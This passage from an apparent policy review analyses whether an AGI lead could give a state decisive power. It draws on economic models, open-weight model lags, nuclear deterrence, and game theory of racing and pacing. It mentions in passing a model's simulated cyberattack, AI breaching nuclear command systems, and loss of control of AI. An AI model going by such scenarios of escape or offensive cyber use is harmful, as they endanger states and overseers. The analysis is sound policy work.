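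Even if each gap would shrink on its own, the lead grows when the product of the two feedbacks exceeds the product of the two catch-up rates, or βρ > λxλz. If the technology gap is held at 1, the deployment gap grows until it reaches ρ/|λz|, where catching up cancels the growth. A deployment gap of that size pushes the technology gap up at a rate of βρ/|λz|, while catching up pulls the technology gap down at a rate of |λx|. The push is stronger exactly when βρ > λxλz.

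Sytsma gives illustrative values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI progress slows and followers catch up quickly. In the "development flywheel", AI doesn't directly speed up its own improvement, but learning from use is very strong.

| Case | βρ | λxλz | If hardware is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | The gap closes |
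| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | The gap widens |
| "Stable gap" | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | The gap widens |

The name of the third case, "stable gap", is misleading because the gap is stable only if hardware is scarce. When the leader runs short of chips or power, it cannot use its AI as widely, and the feedback has to run through investment in hardware. The lead then grows only if βμ > λx(λh + μ), where μ is the strength of that investment and λh is the hardware gap's own tendency to shrink. In this case the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the lead shrinks.

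Scarce hardware slows the flywheel but does not stop it. The gaps in that case eventually double about once every four and a half years when hardware is scarce, compared with about once a year when it is plentiful. In Sytsma's model, when hardware is plentiful, slow investment similarly delays the growth of an income gap without preventing it.

### What the simulations can and cannot show

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, split evenly between head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and between fast and slow investment. With a six-month head start and fast investment, the two blocs converged in 20.2% of runs and diverged mildly in 27.0%. In the other 52.8%, the leader's income per head reached at least 100 times the follower's. To open a 100-fold gap from equality in 20 years, the leader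 has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

A longer head start had little effect on how often the blocs diverged, but it made extreme divergence more common. With fast investment, a 100-fold gap appeared in 45.8% of runs with a three-month head start and 62.0% of runs with a two-year head start.

In the mildly divergent runs, the leader's income per head after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. A difference in growth of about 1.3 percentage points a year would produce that gap, and such differences are common between countries today. No government would call a lead of 30% decisive, though Sytsma counts these runs as decisive because their gaps would go on widening. Income per head also leaves out population. A bloc with a quarter of its rival's people needs four times the income per head to have an economy of the same size.

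The 100-fold figure depends mostly on the assumed chance of a self-reinforcing intelligence explosion, in which better AI directly helps the leader pull further ahead. This happens when λx is positive. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive value. Of these, 1,942 (78%) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. Runs with a positive λx therefore made up 96% of those that reached the gap. At these rates, a one-in-five chance of self-reinforcement would imply about a 20% chance of a 100-fold gap, compared with 51% across all runs.

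The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much AI could speed up software progress. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which makes the gap grow by about 0.5 a year. But his equation multiplies λx by the existing gap, so 0.50 produces that growth only when the gap is 1. When the gap is below 1, it grows more slowly than the estimate. Once the gap reaches 4, it grows by 2 a year, four times as fast as the estimate supports. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, the gap would level off at some very large size.

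He also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, which removes the bottleneck Narayanan expects from work people still have to do. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though differences in deployment matter less while human labour remains important. Other simplifications also favour the leader. The blocs do not trade apart from the flow of capital, the follower cannot form new alliances, and the leader never loses control of its AI.

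The model is more useful for comparing kinds of advantage than for estimating how likely each is. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower starts to resist once the leader is five times as rich. In the strongest version of "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains it needs to expand. This prevented a 100-fold gap in 11.5% of cases with an intelligence explosion and delayed it by 1.3 years on average in the rest of those cases. Without an intelligence explosion, it prevented the gap in 92.8% of cases. The milder "ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Even at its strongest, it prevented the gap in 0.8% of cases with an intelligence explosion and 19.3% of cases without one.

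The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs, and it assumes that the follower can deny the leader anything at all. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would have little control over its rival's chips. At present the leader, the United States, is the one restricting chip exports. Still, the contrast is large and has a clear cause. Denial weakens learning from use and investment in hardware, and if those drive the lead, weakening them can end it. If better AI is directly producing better AI, that learning and investment are only part of what drives the lead.

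### How far behind the followers are

Release dates give some evidence of how quickly followers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with the first public closed model to reach the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched or beaten that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

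By this measure, China is about three months behind the best public American models. The lag has no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it for download in November. So far, these figures show no sign of the unbeatable lead that Anthropic once predicted to investors.

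Other estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of software tasks that models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns for open models and has an interest in showing a small lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Some developers training their models to do well on well-known tests could explain the difference. Three months is therefore probably an underestimate for tasks that models haven't been trained for.

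All these comparisons use public models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company keeps its best model private for six months and Moonshot releases its own at once, a three-month gap between the public releases means a true gap of nine months. The hidden lead matters most in an intelligence explosion, when the company would have the strongest reasons to use its best AI for research instead of selling it.

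*Against racing to AGI* argues that a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. Perhaps no single step in AI ability brings decisive power, and a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To be 15 levels ahead of a rival three months behind, the leader would have to advance one level every six days. Only an intelligence explosion could produce such a pace. But the leader would then have very little time to check its systems, and if it lost control of them, it would lose its advantage.

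### Copying, theft and chips

Followers can catch up partly because someone else has shown them what works. They can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation and may require only ordinary paid access. Distillation keeps followers close behind the leader but cannot put them ahead, and it stops working if the leader withdraws its best models from sale. By withdrawing them, the leader also gives up revenue and the chance to learn from customers.

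That experience may be more valuable than it used to be. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed companies could pull ahead by continually training their models on user feedback, which developers of downloadable models find harder to collect. This is the flywheel in Sytsma's model, with a large β. The lags above are not yet growing.

Theft could close a gap much faster. *Against racing to AGI* cites a scale of five security levels. A company at the top level could withstand the most determined attacks by a powerful state. In 2025 the AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the United States itself prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI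 technology if China gets it first.

A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. If the leader's AI doubles in some useful ability every four months and the thief needs two months to get its copy working, the leader's AI will have improved 1.4-fold by then, leaving the thief about 30% behind. If the leader's AI doubles every two weeks, it will be 16 times as good as the stolen copy after the same delay. Theft therefore narrows the gap most when progress is slow, and a thief facing an intelligence explosion would have to steal repeatedly. It would also need enough chips to use what it stole.

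A country's supply of chips probably limits what it can do with AI more than the quality of its best model does. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan's testimony to a congressional committee (2026), describes how Chinese companies manage with fewer chips. Some of their models use only part of the network to process each word. DeepSeek found a way for models to keep track of long texts with less computing power, which the Chinese company Z.ai then adopted, and Moonshot developed a different method that handles up to a million tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. Such methods help explain how China stays close on test scores despite American export controls.

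If two countries have equally good AI, the one that can run five times as many copies is more powerful. In Sytsma's model, when hardware is scarce, the leader's advantage in income per head is its technology advantage multiplied by its hardware advantage. If the leader's technology is 1.2 times as good and its hardware lets it put three times as much labour to work, its income per head is 3.6 times the follower's. Test scores would reflect only the technology advantage, which is the smaller of the two.

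A country can also be ahead in one respect and behind in another. China, for example, could lead in deployment while trailing in technology if its drive for adoption succeeds. Sytsma's simulations leave out such cases, because his leader always starts level or ahead in all three respects. A split lead could reverse the outcome. In the flywheel case with plentiful hardware, suppose a country's technology is 1.65 times as good as its rival's but its deployment is half as extensive. By Sytsma's equations, it loses its technological lead after about a year and then falls further and further behind in both.

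### From capability to power

An income gap is still only a gap in income. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, because each would have to find valuable tasks for it that it could do at a reasonable cost. The report lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world see
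- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Some of these could hurt the leader. A country that lost control of its AI might be worse off than the one it had beaten. CNAS also recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects and keep American society from disintegrating.

Influence over information is perhaps the hardest advantage to turn into lasting power. James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI propaganda will probably increase distrust and division rather than make a population believe whatever the leader wants. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar point about occupied countries, where people may resist harder if they suspect that any message favouring the occupier comes from its AI. Division can still help an attacker by making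 it harder for the target country to act, but every country with good AI could spread division.

### Cleverness and speed in war

Weisiger, a political scientist, distinguishes between the military advantages of AI that makes better decisions and AI that makes faster ones. The advantage of better decisions is limited because a sensible enemy avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender has troops to block only one. If the attacker chooses by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligent defender will block the right road only half the time.

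Many famous victories were gambles. When Germany conquered France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had understood sooner and sent their forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off the advancing German army. AGI might have identified Germany's plan as the best one, but it would still have been risky. Against an enemy that has dug in, dispersed and hidden its forces, AGI might find the attack with the fewest losses, but those losses could still be heavy.

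Speed is more dangerous, since swarms of drones could overwhelm local defences by reacting faster than people can. But in Ukraine both sides countered each other's drones with jamming and even nets. Weisiger expects any effective new weapon to become the enemy's main target, so an army would need a constant supply of replacements, and factory output would limit what its AI could achieve. Fearon adds that turning an idea for a weapon into a working force takes thousands of small decisions by people and organisations with different interests. AI that also ran the factories would remove some of these delays, but not within a few months unless the factories already existed.

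Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers, because better sensors and targeting make it deadlier to cross open ground. But he allows that if only one side could repair all its own software and disable its enemy's communications, it might win quickly with ordinary weapons.

Weisiger, too, thinks cyberattack is where AGI would most plausibly outperform people, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, partly because the most critical systems are air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to outside networks. His article appeared in November 2025, a year before AISI reported GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the simulated network Zero Energy. That test didn't involve a military network or active defenders, but it does make a decisive cyberattack more plausible against a country that is slow to improve its defences.

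Military victory may not bring political control either. The United States defeated the governments of Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the kind of government it wanted on either country, and Weisiger argues that a lack of military strength was not the reason. These examples are less relevant to a state that has AI to replace the soldiers, police and officials an occupation needs, as Gubrud imagined in 1997, because it would need less cooperation from the people it ruled.

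### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the follower

The main argument against a decisive military advantage is based on nuclear weapons. Lawfare says that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to destroy an attacker's cities even after suffering a nuclear attack.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy but is fairly safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may care more about what is at stake and so accept more risk. On this argument, the leader could not conquer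 a nuclear-armed follower even with 100 times its income.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons in separate places and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. It also could not rehearse the attack, so however intelligent its AI was, it would have little basis for trusting its estimates of these chances.

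The enemy can also make the task harder with measures that don't require AGI. Fearon's examples include decoys, submarines that patrol inland waters such as Lake Baikal, and bombs hidden in the attacker's country. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

The calculation is weak because the chances may not be independent. If an AI found one flaw in the system leaders use to give orders, it might stop all 200 weapons at once. Fearon answers that this would work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. He also recommends stricter air-gapping, which is a reasonable answer for a state that knows about the danger, but less so for one whose systems AI has already entered undetected.

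*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers, June 2026) argues the opposite on the basis of cost. It says that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware tenfold. A country with an AI lead could then build what it needed for a successful first strike faster than its rivals could build countermeasures. If the leader now has to spend ten dollars to offset each dollar its rival spends on missiles, a tenfold fall in its costs would let it break even.

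This argument assumes that the rival's costs stay high. A follower only three months behind in AI could soon make cheaper missiles and decoys too. The lead would have to last at least as long as it takes to build and deploy thousands of sensors and interceptors, which means years unless robots greatly speed up construction. Fearon's argument is therefore strong against a lead of a few months, but against a lead of a decade, or the decades' worth of progress that Aschenbrenner imagines packed into a few years, it depends on the follower continuing to find countermeasures to weapons it may not understand.

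A lead in AGI could be decisive much sooner against countries without their own nuclear weapons, which is most of them. Fearon also concedes that a lead might help a state seize disputed territory that a nuclear-armed rival did not consider vital. An advantage could therefore be decisive against dozens of countries while falling well short of the complete world domination Bostrom describes.

### The American nuclear monopoly

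The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. This monopoly on an entirely new kind of weapon lasted about 49 months, roughly 16 times as long as China's current lag in public AI models. It did not prevent the Soviet Union from tightening its control over Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

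America's early nuclear monopoly fits most of the reasons for doubting that a lead in AGI would be decisive. Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. America also had only a handful of bombs in the first two years, so it had a monopoly on the technology before it had a large arsenal. Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly today would let a country win ordinary international disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against enemies without nuclear weapons.

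The American nuclear monopoly is still only one case, and its outcome reflects what American leaders chose to do as well as what they could have done. Another government might have threatened Moscow, or attacked once it had enough bombs. Unlike the bomb, AGI could also be used to design better bombs, build bombers and increase factory output, all at once. A state with AGI might therefore build a large force much faster than the United States did after 1945. However, its rivals might catch up in months, rather than the four years the Soviet Union took.

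## How strategy changes with the answers

A government that expects rivals to catch up within months should plan differently from one that expects to stay ahead for years. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that most confident advice about AI depends on assumptions of this kind, which people seldom state. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman has built AI systems for the US government.

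### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions, each with two possible answers. AI may accelerate towards superintelligence, or stay "bounded and jagged", very strong at some tasks but limited overall for a long time. Breakthroughs may be easy or hard for rivals to copy. China may be racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using AI and planning to imitate American breakthroughs later. The answers combine into eight possible worlds.

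China is racing in all three of the worlds below. Worlds One and Three differ only in how easy it is to catch up, and Worlds Three and Seven only in whether AI reaches superintelligence.

| | World One | World Three | World Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Bounded and jagged |
| Catching up | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| America's main task | Get there first and protect the lead | Withstand AI-enabled attacks | Spread American systems abroad |
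| Controls on chip exports | As tight as officials can enforce | Useful for buying time, unless China has good chips of its own | Little benefit, possibly harmful |
| Secrecy | Close to that of a military programme | Little protection, since rivals soon copy | Little value, so open models may be better |

A "Manhattan Project 2.0", with public money and emergency powers over industry, is worth considering only in World One. World Two differs only in that China is not racing. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could then reach superintelligence without mobilising and would have room to slow down for safety. In World Three, rivals would soon have whatever a secret project built. They argue that the United States should still race "defensively", because being even briefly behind a rival with superintelligence would be dangerous. In World Seven, the government would do better to help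 American firms build data centres and networks abroad before Chinese firms do.

The prospects for a deal with China change too. In World One, both countries have reason to fear losing control of superintelligence, but each could gain so much by cheating that an agreement to slow down would be fragile. In World Three, a deal might be easier to reach because a lead gained by cheating would not last and both governments would want to keep superintelligence away from terrorists and rogue states.

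Some policies make sense in most of the eight worlds. The United States needs chips, data centres and electricity whether it is racing towards superintelligence or selling ordinary AI services. Sullivan and Feldman also list robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, risk management, the spread of American systems abroad, and cooperation with allies. These policies are sensible, but few people in Washington oppose them. People disagree more about policies such as a crash programme, export controls and open models, which are right in some worlds and wrong in others.

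For those, Sullivan and Feldman recommend choosing the most likely world as a base case, then checking what each policy would do in the others and whether the government could reverse it. A government can lift an export control within weeks, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. That favours keeping the controls while the answers are uncertain. But the controls may push China to build its own chip industry, and lifting them later would not undo that.

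The answers that define the eight worlds are also linked. Suppose there is a 30% chance of superintelligence, a 40% chance that catching up is hard and a 50% chance that China is racing. If these are independent, World One has a 6% chance. But China is more likely to race if it thinks that superintelligence is near and that it could not recover from a late start. If China would race 90% of the time in those conditions, the chance of World One is almost 11%. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge this link. They expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first, so World Two might not last long.

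The eight worlds have no clear place for a slow but complete transition, because in each of them AI either accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off. They therefore leave out the gradual loss of human power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Sullivan and Feldman also would not ask whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous until it seemed within reach. A government in World One needs the answer before it starts to race, since winning is worth little if nobody can control the superintelligence.

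### What people do when they expect a first-mover advantage

Governments base their decisions on what they believe about AGI, so a false belief can matter as much as a true one. RAND has studied such decisions in its "Day After AGI" exercises, two-hour simulations in which players advise the American president during a crisis. Rich Girven of RAND says the team ran 52 of them in about a year, using nine scenarios.

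*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views on the value of being first also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

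These discussions among volunteers in six short games cannot show that the belief caused the advice. Someone who already favours a hard line on China may find a first-mover advantage easier to believe in. Still, a Chinese plan and a company's claim were enough for players to consider risking a crisis, whether or not anyone in the scenario had built AGI. Gubrud expected an arms race to begin this way.

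### When racing is the best choice

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) calculate how large a first-mover advantage has to be before racing becomes a country's best choice whatever its rival does. In their model, two countries each choose between cautious development and racing, which puts speed ahead of safety. Exactly one country builds AGI and gets *A*, while the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Racing by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse, loss of control or war.

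Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that races raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and pays *c*. So racing is better if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the rival races, the country incurs *c* whatever it does, so it should race too. When the inequality holds, the countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. When the inequality fails, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do whatever the other does.

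A smaller first-mover advantage can reduce the gain from racing against a cautious rival to less than *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. If coming second is worth 20, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16, which is more than *c*. If coming second is worth 60, the gain is 0.2 × 40, or 8, which is less than *c*. The table gives a country's expected payoff for each choice.

| | Second place worth 20: rival cautious | Second place worth 20: rival races | Second place worth 60: rival cautious | Second place worth 60: rival races |
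|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 60 | 34 | 80 | 62 |
| Race | 66 | 50 | 78 | 70 |

With the larger advantage, a country does better by racing whether its rival races or is cautious, but with the smaller one it should be cautious if it expects its rival to be. The best choice changes when the gap between first and second place falls below 50, even though the danger stays the same.

Removing the dilemma doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each country must still trust the other. Suppose the gain from racing against a cautious rival is *g*. Compared with racing, a cautious country gains *c* − *g* if its rival is cautious too and loses *g* if the rival races. Caution is therefore the better choice only if the country thinks its rival will be cautious with a probability above *g*/*c*. In the second case this threshold is 80%, which would require a lot of trust between the United States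 and China. If second place were worth 80, the threshold would be 40%. With the original gap it is 160%, so no assurance would be enough. Inspections and other ways of checking what a rival is doing are therefore useful only once the first-mover advantage is small enough.

Whether governments race depends on the advantage they expect. If both believe second place is worth 20 when it is really worth 80, they will race and get 80 each, though they would have got 90 each by being cautious.

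Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with useful AI products along the way. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If each country sticks to one approach throughout, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*g* − *c*) < *C* − *F*

*C* is what a country earns in a round when both are cautious, and *F* is what it would earn by racing alone. With the larger advantage, *g* − *c* is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, *C* has to exceed *F* by only 0.67 for caution to be worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, *C* has to exceed *F* by 6. A country that thinks AGI is close therefore has more reason to race. But *C* may not exceed *F* at all, because customers pay for stronger models and a company that races will often have them sooner.

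The model also assumes that the two countries are identical and that AGI will arrive. It leaves out any benefit from letting a rival go first and learning from its mistakes. It is useful for seeing which beliefs would have to change for the race to stop, but we cannot use it to find the true values.

### Racing towards a disaster both sides would share

In RAND's model, a large enough danger makes cooperation possible. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the danger makes no difference. He imagines two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both suffer a loss *D*. The expected payoffs are:

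Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), which doesn't contain *D*. But deploying is worth more than nothing only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each state deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects to lose by deploying.

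Let *I* be 1, π be 0.5 and *S* be zero, so that the winner takes everything. States then deploy once AGI is worth more than 2, however large the loss from a disaster would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 12 if that loss is 10, or more than 102 if it is 100. A worse disaster therefore makes the suicide region larger.

The two models disagree less than they seem to. In RAND's model, too, the danger stops affecting the choice once the rival is racing, because both options then carry the same loss, *c*. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and cannot be persuaded to stop, while RAND's model starts before either side has decided whether to race. A government that accepts Tan's assumption without checking it may start the race it fears.

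Both results also depend on the assumption that caution by only one side does nothing to reduce the danger. If the harm in RAND's model came only when a racing country won, a cautious country could prevent it by winning. With second place worth 60, caution against a racing rival would then be the better choice if *c* were above about 27.

Tan finds that concern about safety can speed up the race. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra incentive to go first, equal to the harm from a disaster, *D*, times the difference in their chances of producing a safe system. If *D* is 100 and a developer rates its own system 60% likely to be safe and its rival's 50%, the extra incentive is 10. Rivals often each believe they are the more careful one, and at most one can be right. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have all justified building advanced AI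 partly by their doubts about who else would build it.

Sharing the gains would help the two sides avoid the suicide region. In the example with a disaster cost of 10, the region disappears if the follower is guaranteed about 45% of AGI's value. With a cost of 100, the required share rises to 49.5%. Few leaders would promise a rival that much, and few rivals would believe the promise. Tan also proposes making developers liable for twice the shared loss. This might deter them beforehand, but no court could collect after an existential disaster.

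Other models of the race reach different conclusions. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation would bring the most growth, but each country's best choice is to sabotage the other unless shared dangers build up enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Game theory can show what follows from assumptions about first-mover advantage, but those assumptions must come from evidence about real leads.

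### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tried to build it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises their forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and so will stop it with cyberattacks on its data centres or, if necessary, physical attacks on its computing and energy infrastructure.

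In RAND's model, the threat of sabotage makes racing less likely to succeed. When second place is worth 20 and a racing country beats a cautious one 70% of the time, the gain from racing is 16. If possible sabotage cut the 70% to 60%, the gain would fall to 8, below the shared cost of 10. The threat can therefore deter racing even if sabotage isn't certain. But it also creates a new danger, because the country under attack may hit back.

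Deterrence by sabotage relies on all three conditions more than the other two strategies do. States would not risk a war over superintelligence unless they believed it was possible and would be decisive. They must also be able to recognise a bid for it in time. The strategy works best if progress is sudden enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to notice. If AI improves gradually in dozens of ordinary data centres, no single step justifies an attack. If it improves explosively through better software on existing chips, outsiders may see very little before it is too late to act.

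Sabotage must also set the project back by more than a few weeks, and the victim must prefer stopping to retaliating. Root's model suggests that the victim may retaliate. Its two countries end up sabotaging each other instead of holding back, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, so that neither country fears that the other is about to subjugate it.

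### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, 2026), Frelinger and Mueller start from the same fear but propose a strategy for surviving a rival's breakthrough, not for winning the race or slowing it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They take their inspiration from the Cold War, when secure second strikes helped make the nuclear rivalry more stable.

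Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on knowing when AGI will arrive. Data centres that can withstand an attack are useful in all eight of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds, even if progress stops tomorrow. It also makes coming second less bad. If better defences raised the value of second place from 20 to 60, as in the example above, the country that built them would no longer need to race against a cautious rival.

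A resilient country's rival might still need to race. Suppose the United States raised the value of its own second place to 60 while China's stayed at 20. China would then race whatever the United States did, and in RAND's model the best reply to a racing rival is to race. American resilience would limit the damage from losing, but it would not end the race unless China felt safe as well. This is a good reason to combine Rideout with the assurance that Mazarr recommends, and perhaps to welcome some Chinese defences.

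Rideout also assumes that a country can survive being behind for a while. That is plausible if its rival has a three-month lead and new software is slow to yield new weapons. It is less plausible in an intelligence explosion. In Sytsma's economic model, once better AI was directly producing better AI, a follower that resisted late seldom prevented an extreme gap. A country might then ride out the first attack but fall further behind before the next.

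### Slowing down the leaders

A third strategy is to slow the development of the strongest models so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly, partly because progress had sped up drastically since the summer. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under these principles, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help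 build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The 90-day wait sets the company back by less than 90 days, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would double the speed of research, they do in 90 days with the old one what would have taken 45 days with the new one, so the company loses 45 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the company loses 81 days. The rule therefore delays the company most during an intelligence explosion, which is also when people most need time to check the models.

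The best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December. If only American companies observed a 90-day wait, and each wait shortened their lead by 45 days, two waits would use up nearly all of it. The real loss would probably be smaller, since followers that copy the leader slow down when the leader does. American companies may also have a longer lead than public releases suggest. But pacing in one country can last only as long as that country's lead, and after that it needs an agreement with China.

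Pacing also assumes that extra time makes AI safer. Amodei says the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. Tan's model makes the same assumption and gives the chance of a safe system after τ years of safety research as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.5, two years of research leave a 37% chance of failure, and another 90 days reduce it to about 32%. That is a large benefit if failure means catastrophe, but nobody knows λ, and it could be close to zero if researchers lack the right ideas. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work will make AI turn out well.

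According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related objection, although he wants regulation. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but he doesn't trust the industry to police itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down.

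Some of the plan would favour big companies, since start-ups can less easily afford audits and resident evaluators. But the waiting period would restrict whoever has the strongest model and give followers time to catch up. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to exempt small developers from the costlier rules, but a weak argument against the waiting period.

### AGI as a legal trigger

A speed limit on AI development needs a rule for when it applies, and AGI works badly as that rule, as OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft shows. The agreement let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology by declaring that it had reached AGI, and in 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed to tie the term to systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit.

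In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. The panel took the decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from it, but the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI. Six months later the companies reportedly replaced the AGI clause with a fixed date.

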